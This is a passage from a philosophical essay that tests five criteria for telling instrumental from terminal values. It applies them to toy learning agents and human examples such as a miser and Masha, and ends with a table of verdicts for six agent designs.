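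More capable models came closer to this pattern, which is evidence that their preferences are organized as means and ends, even though nobody built them as planners. But a model that had only stored how good each situation was would fit the pattern equally well. To test sensitivity, researchers would have to change a scenario, for example by raising the second start's chance from 20% to 70%, and check whether the model's rating rose too.

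The dependence on time may be less damaging than it looks. Whether a lump of sugar dissolves in water within ten seconds depends on the temperature and the stirring, but sugar is soluble either way. The criterion needs a stated time limit. Someone who must rely on a robot this afternoon should ask whether its values would follow a change by then. The drawback is that whether a stored number counts as instrumental can differ between that person and the robot's mechanic, who has a year and can retrain it.

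### Passing through or piling up

Under the role criterion, whether a value is instrumental or terminal depends on what the agent does with the thing it values. Someone who wants money as a means eventually spends it, while a miser keeps it. Of the five criteria, this one concerns harm most directly. Marklund and colleagues used a three-state world to show that an agent that treats a means as an end can stop at the means and get the worst possible result.

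But people also pile up means. A cautious couple may save for forty years against illnesses that never come and die with most of the money unspent, though they valued it only for the security it gave. And many ends don't pile up. Someone may want to see one total eclipse for its own sake and have no wish to see a second. So whether people accumulate something doesn't prove whether it is an end or a means.

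Considering what people would do if their money became useless separates the couple from a true miser, but only by using the sensitivity criterion again. If the government withdrew their banknotes from circulation and refused to exchange them, the couple would throw theirs away, while the miser might keep his.

The other response is to look at learning instead of behavior, and ask whether the agent revises the number to predict reward or revises its other numbers to serve it. That worked for the two agents that each stored a 9 for the key room, but it requires an agent that is still learning. Suppose an agent that looks one step ahead eats the spoiled food in the separate pen and lowers its stored value for the food to 0, but its learning is turned off before it can correct anything else. In the key room, it compares 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 for waiting with 0 for going on, and it waits forever because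 nothing can now lower the 9.

This agent behaves exactly as one rewarded for the room would, but its value of 9 for the room began as a prediction about food, and its reward function assigns the room no reward. If a value's role is defined by behavior, the room has become an end through an accident of timing. Defining role by how learning changes the number leaves the question unanswered, because the agent isn't learning.

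### How firmly the agent holds a goal

Some AI safety researchers think it is a mistake to sort values into instrumental and terminal, and they compare it to sorting genes. A biologist could call the genes for chlorophyll "terminal", because they hardly ever change, and call a plant's other genes "instrumental", because they help pass the chlorophyll genes on. These labels would even lead to some correct predictions, since other genes do evolve in ways that fit the chlorophyll genes. But nothing in evolution aims at chlorophyll. The chlorophyll genes hardly ever change because they came early and many other genes came to depend on them, so replacing them now would break too much.

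On this proposal, people's goals develop in a similar way. A child starts with a few goals and finds strategies for reaching them. Some of these strategies become goals themselves, which then need their own strategies. One can ask which goals are easy to replace and which have power over others, instead of asking which are terminal.

Cached values fit this picture well. Correcting the key room's value of 9 means also correcting every value built on it. If one path leads to the room, the agent has one other value to correct, but if fifty paths lead there, it has fifty, and it will keep going to the wrong place until it has updated them all. A number can therefore become harder to replace as more of the agent's values come to depend on it, even if its original purpose stays the same. This also helps explain Mill's miser, since money is useful for almost everything and almost every plan a person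 makes may come to depend on having it.

Critics answer that something can be hard to replace without being an end. A family may have chosen its house, jobs and school assuming it would have a car. Giving up the car would disrupt all of these, but the family may still want the car only for getting around. Conversely, a sudden wish for ice cream may pass in a minute, even though it is a wish for something enjoyable in itself.

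Instrumental values also depend on beliefs that can be false. Someone who eats spinach only because they believe it is healthy is making a mistake if it isn't, however long they have been eating it, but someone who eats it for the taste is not. A scale of how hard a value is to replace leaves out this difference.

The developmental story has exceptions too. Many people do a job for decades without growing to love it, while others love something the first time they try it. The proposal can allow for both, since it doesn't require every strategy to become a terminal value, but it then needs a way to predict which ones will, which it currently lacks.

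Another question is whether an agent should want its strategies to become entrenched. Suppose a small charity hires staff. It can usually dismiss people who stop helping, but some become hard to remove and may in time push out the founders or change the charity's purpose. A critic of the proposal asked whether the founders shouldn't press a button that would prevent this without any downside. If they should, the old distinction between instrumental and terminal value survives as a standard, by which the founders' aims are the ends and any power the staff gain over those aims is a failure.

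The reply is that no such button exists. Just as an organization can't hire people without giving them some influence, perhaps a mind can't create a useful goal without giving it some independence. The critic then points to small plans, which an agent can work out directly from the goal without creating any new goals, and asks why large ones should be different.

Cached values may provide part of an answer. The planner at the fork needs no stored value for the key room, but a planner facing a long route can't do a full search and has to store something. Anything it stores can then lag behind the end, by an amount that depends on how well the agent corrects it. So the computation that planning requires explains why some independence is hard to avoid, but not why an agent should welcome it.

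Another version of the idea keeps the scale but measures control, meaning whether something in the agent can withdraw a goal that no longer helps. Someone who wants caffeine and finds the coffee machine broken will switch to tea if the wish for caffeine still controls the plan to get coffee, but may otherwise walk a mile to a coffee shop. Control seems a better measure than difficulty alone, because it counts the family's car as a means as long as the family would sell it once it was no use. But this version is very close to the sensitivity criterion, because it measures whether the agent drops a goal that stops helping.

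### Values in the way an agent divides up its options

All five criteria assume that a value is attached to something, such as a room or an action. Aronowitz argues that people also hold values in how they divide up the possibilities before they rate any of them.

Aronowitz's main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist. Masha no longer sees any significance in keeping meat and dairy apart, but she still asks herself "meat or dairy?" when she plans lunch, and she still counts days from sunset. Asking "meat or dairy?" affects what she does, because it can lead to a different meal than asking "spicy or not?" would. Aronowitz concludes that Masha is ambivalent, because she has left her old values behind in one sense but still has them in another.

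The rival view is that such divisions only reflect values that lie elsewhere. Aronowitz accepts this for some artificial agents. Suppose a designer builds machines for a set of hedge mazes and chooses a way for each to represent them. The designer can score each representation c by

value of c = utility of the plan made with c − cost of using c

A machine that trims the hedges in a maze needs to represent their height. One that finds its way out needs only a floor plan, and one that clears the paths needs to represent how heavy the obstacles are. The designer chose each machine's job first and derived the representation from it, so the representation adds nothing to what the machine values, even though an observer could guess the job from it.

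Aronowitz argues that people's divisions don't come about this way, but depend partly on language and culture. In one study, people watched videos and pressed a key whenever they thought a new event had begun. French speakers were more likely than German speakers to press it when someone changed direction, which matches how the two languages describe movement. Redrawing the divisions every time one's values changed would also take a lot of work, since one would have to re-sort everything learned under the old divisions. Aronowitz therefore expects the divisions to keep reflecting old values, though she knows of no study that has looked for this directly.

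Hamza cares about birds and always picks the option he thinks is best for them. But when he buys windows, he compares single panes with double panes, although he knows that the coating matters much more to birds. Aronowitz holds that if he regularly overlooks the distinctions that matter to birds, part of him doesn't value them, whereas the usual view is that he values birds and plans badly. Zaid has no particular feeling for birds, but after years of making plans with a brother who loves them, he categorizes things the way his brother does. Aronowitz thinks this gives him some reason to start caring about birds, though she isn't sure that readers will share that intuition.

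However, a division doesn't show whether someone is for or against what it tracks. A pest controller who wants to keep pigeons off buildings may sort ledges, roofs and windows by how they affect birds just as carefully as Zaid's brother does. Aronowitz notes that the same division can suit many different reward functions. So Masha's question is good evidence that the difference between meat and dairy once mattered to her, but on its own it doesn't show that she still prefers to keep them apart. Aronowitz could reply that paying attention to something is already part of caring about it. That is plausible for Zaid's brother, but the pest controller's attention to birds is far from what "caring" usually means.

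Masha's division is also hard to fit into the five criteria. It came from a religious end, so under the origin criterion it is a leftover means. The division has outlasted that end, so it fails the sensitivity criterion. The role criterion doesn't apply, because a way of sorting lunches isn't something one can pass through or accumulate. The division may also be harder to replace than any single preference, since her knowledge of recipes and restaurants is organized around it.

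### Verdicts on six agents

The table applies each criterion to the key room, for an agent that goes there on its way to the food. "Not a means" doesn't imply "an end", as the examples of Sam and of Mill's creatures of habit show. The runtime column requires both clauses of the test to be met. The origin column follows Butlin, except that it counts the planner's calculation as the origin of its value. Butlin would not call a planner an agent if its programmer had supplied its model, because it would have learned nothing.

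The sensitivity column assumes that agents can keep learning if they normally do, but that developers can't retrain them. The role column shows whether the agent uses its stored value for the room as a prediction of reward or as a reward. The degree column shows how hard the value is to replace, because the degree criterion doesn't divide values into means and ends.

The distilled policy stores only a tendency to turn left. The entries in its row apply only if that tendency is a value. Otherwise, every cell should read "no answer".

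| Agent | Runtime | Origin | Sensitivity | Role | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | means | means | means, at once | means | easy to replace |
| Live value function | not a means | means | means, after more trips or replay | means | takes some learning |
| Frozen value function | not a means | means | not a means | **no answer** | hard to replace |
| Successor representation | not a means, though the agent reads the food's worth | means, though it may have learned the route without any end | means, at once | means | easy if the food changes, harder if the route does |
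| Goal-conditioned policy | not a means if the route is stored; **no answer** if nobody knows whether it works out routes | means, if a training goal counts as an end | **no answer** until one decides whether the end is the goal or its worth | **no answer** | goal easy to replace, route hard |
| Distilled policy | not a means | not a means, unless the teacher's history counts | not a means | **no answer** | hard to replace |
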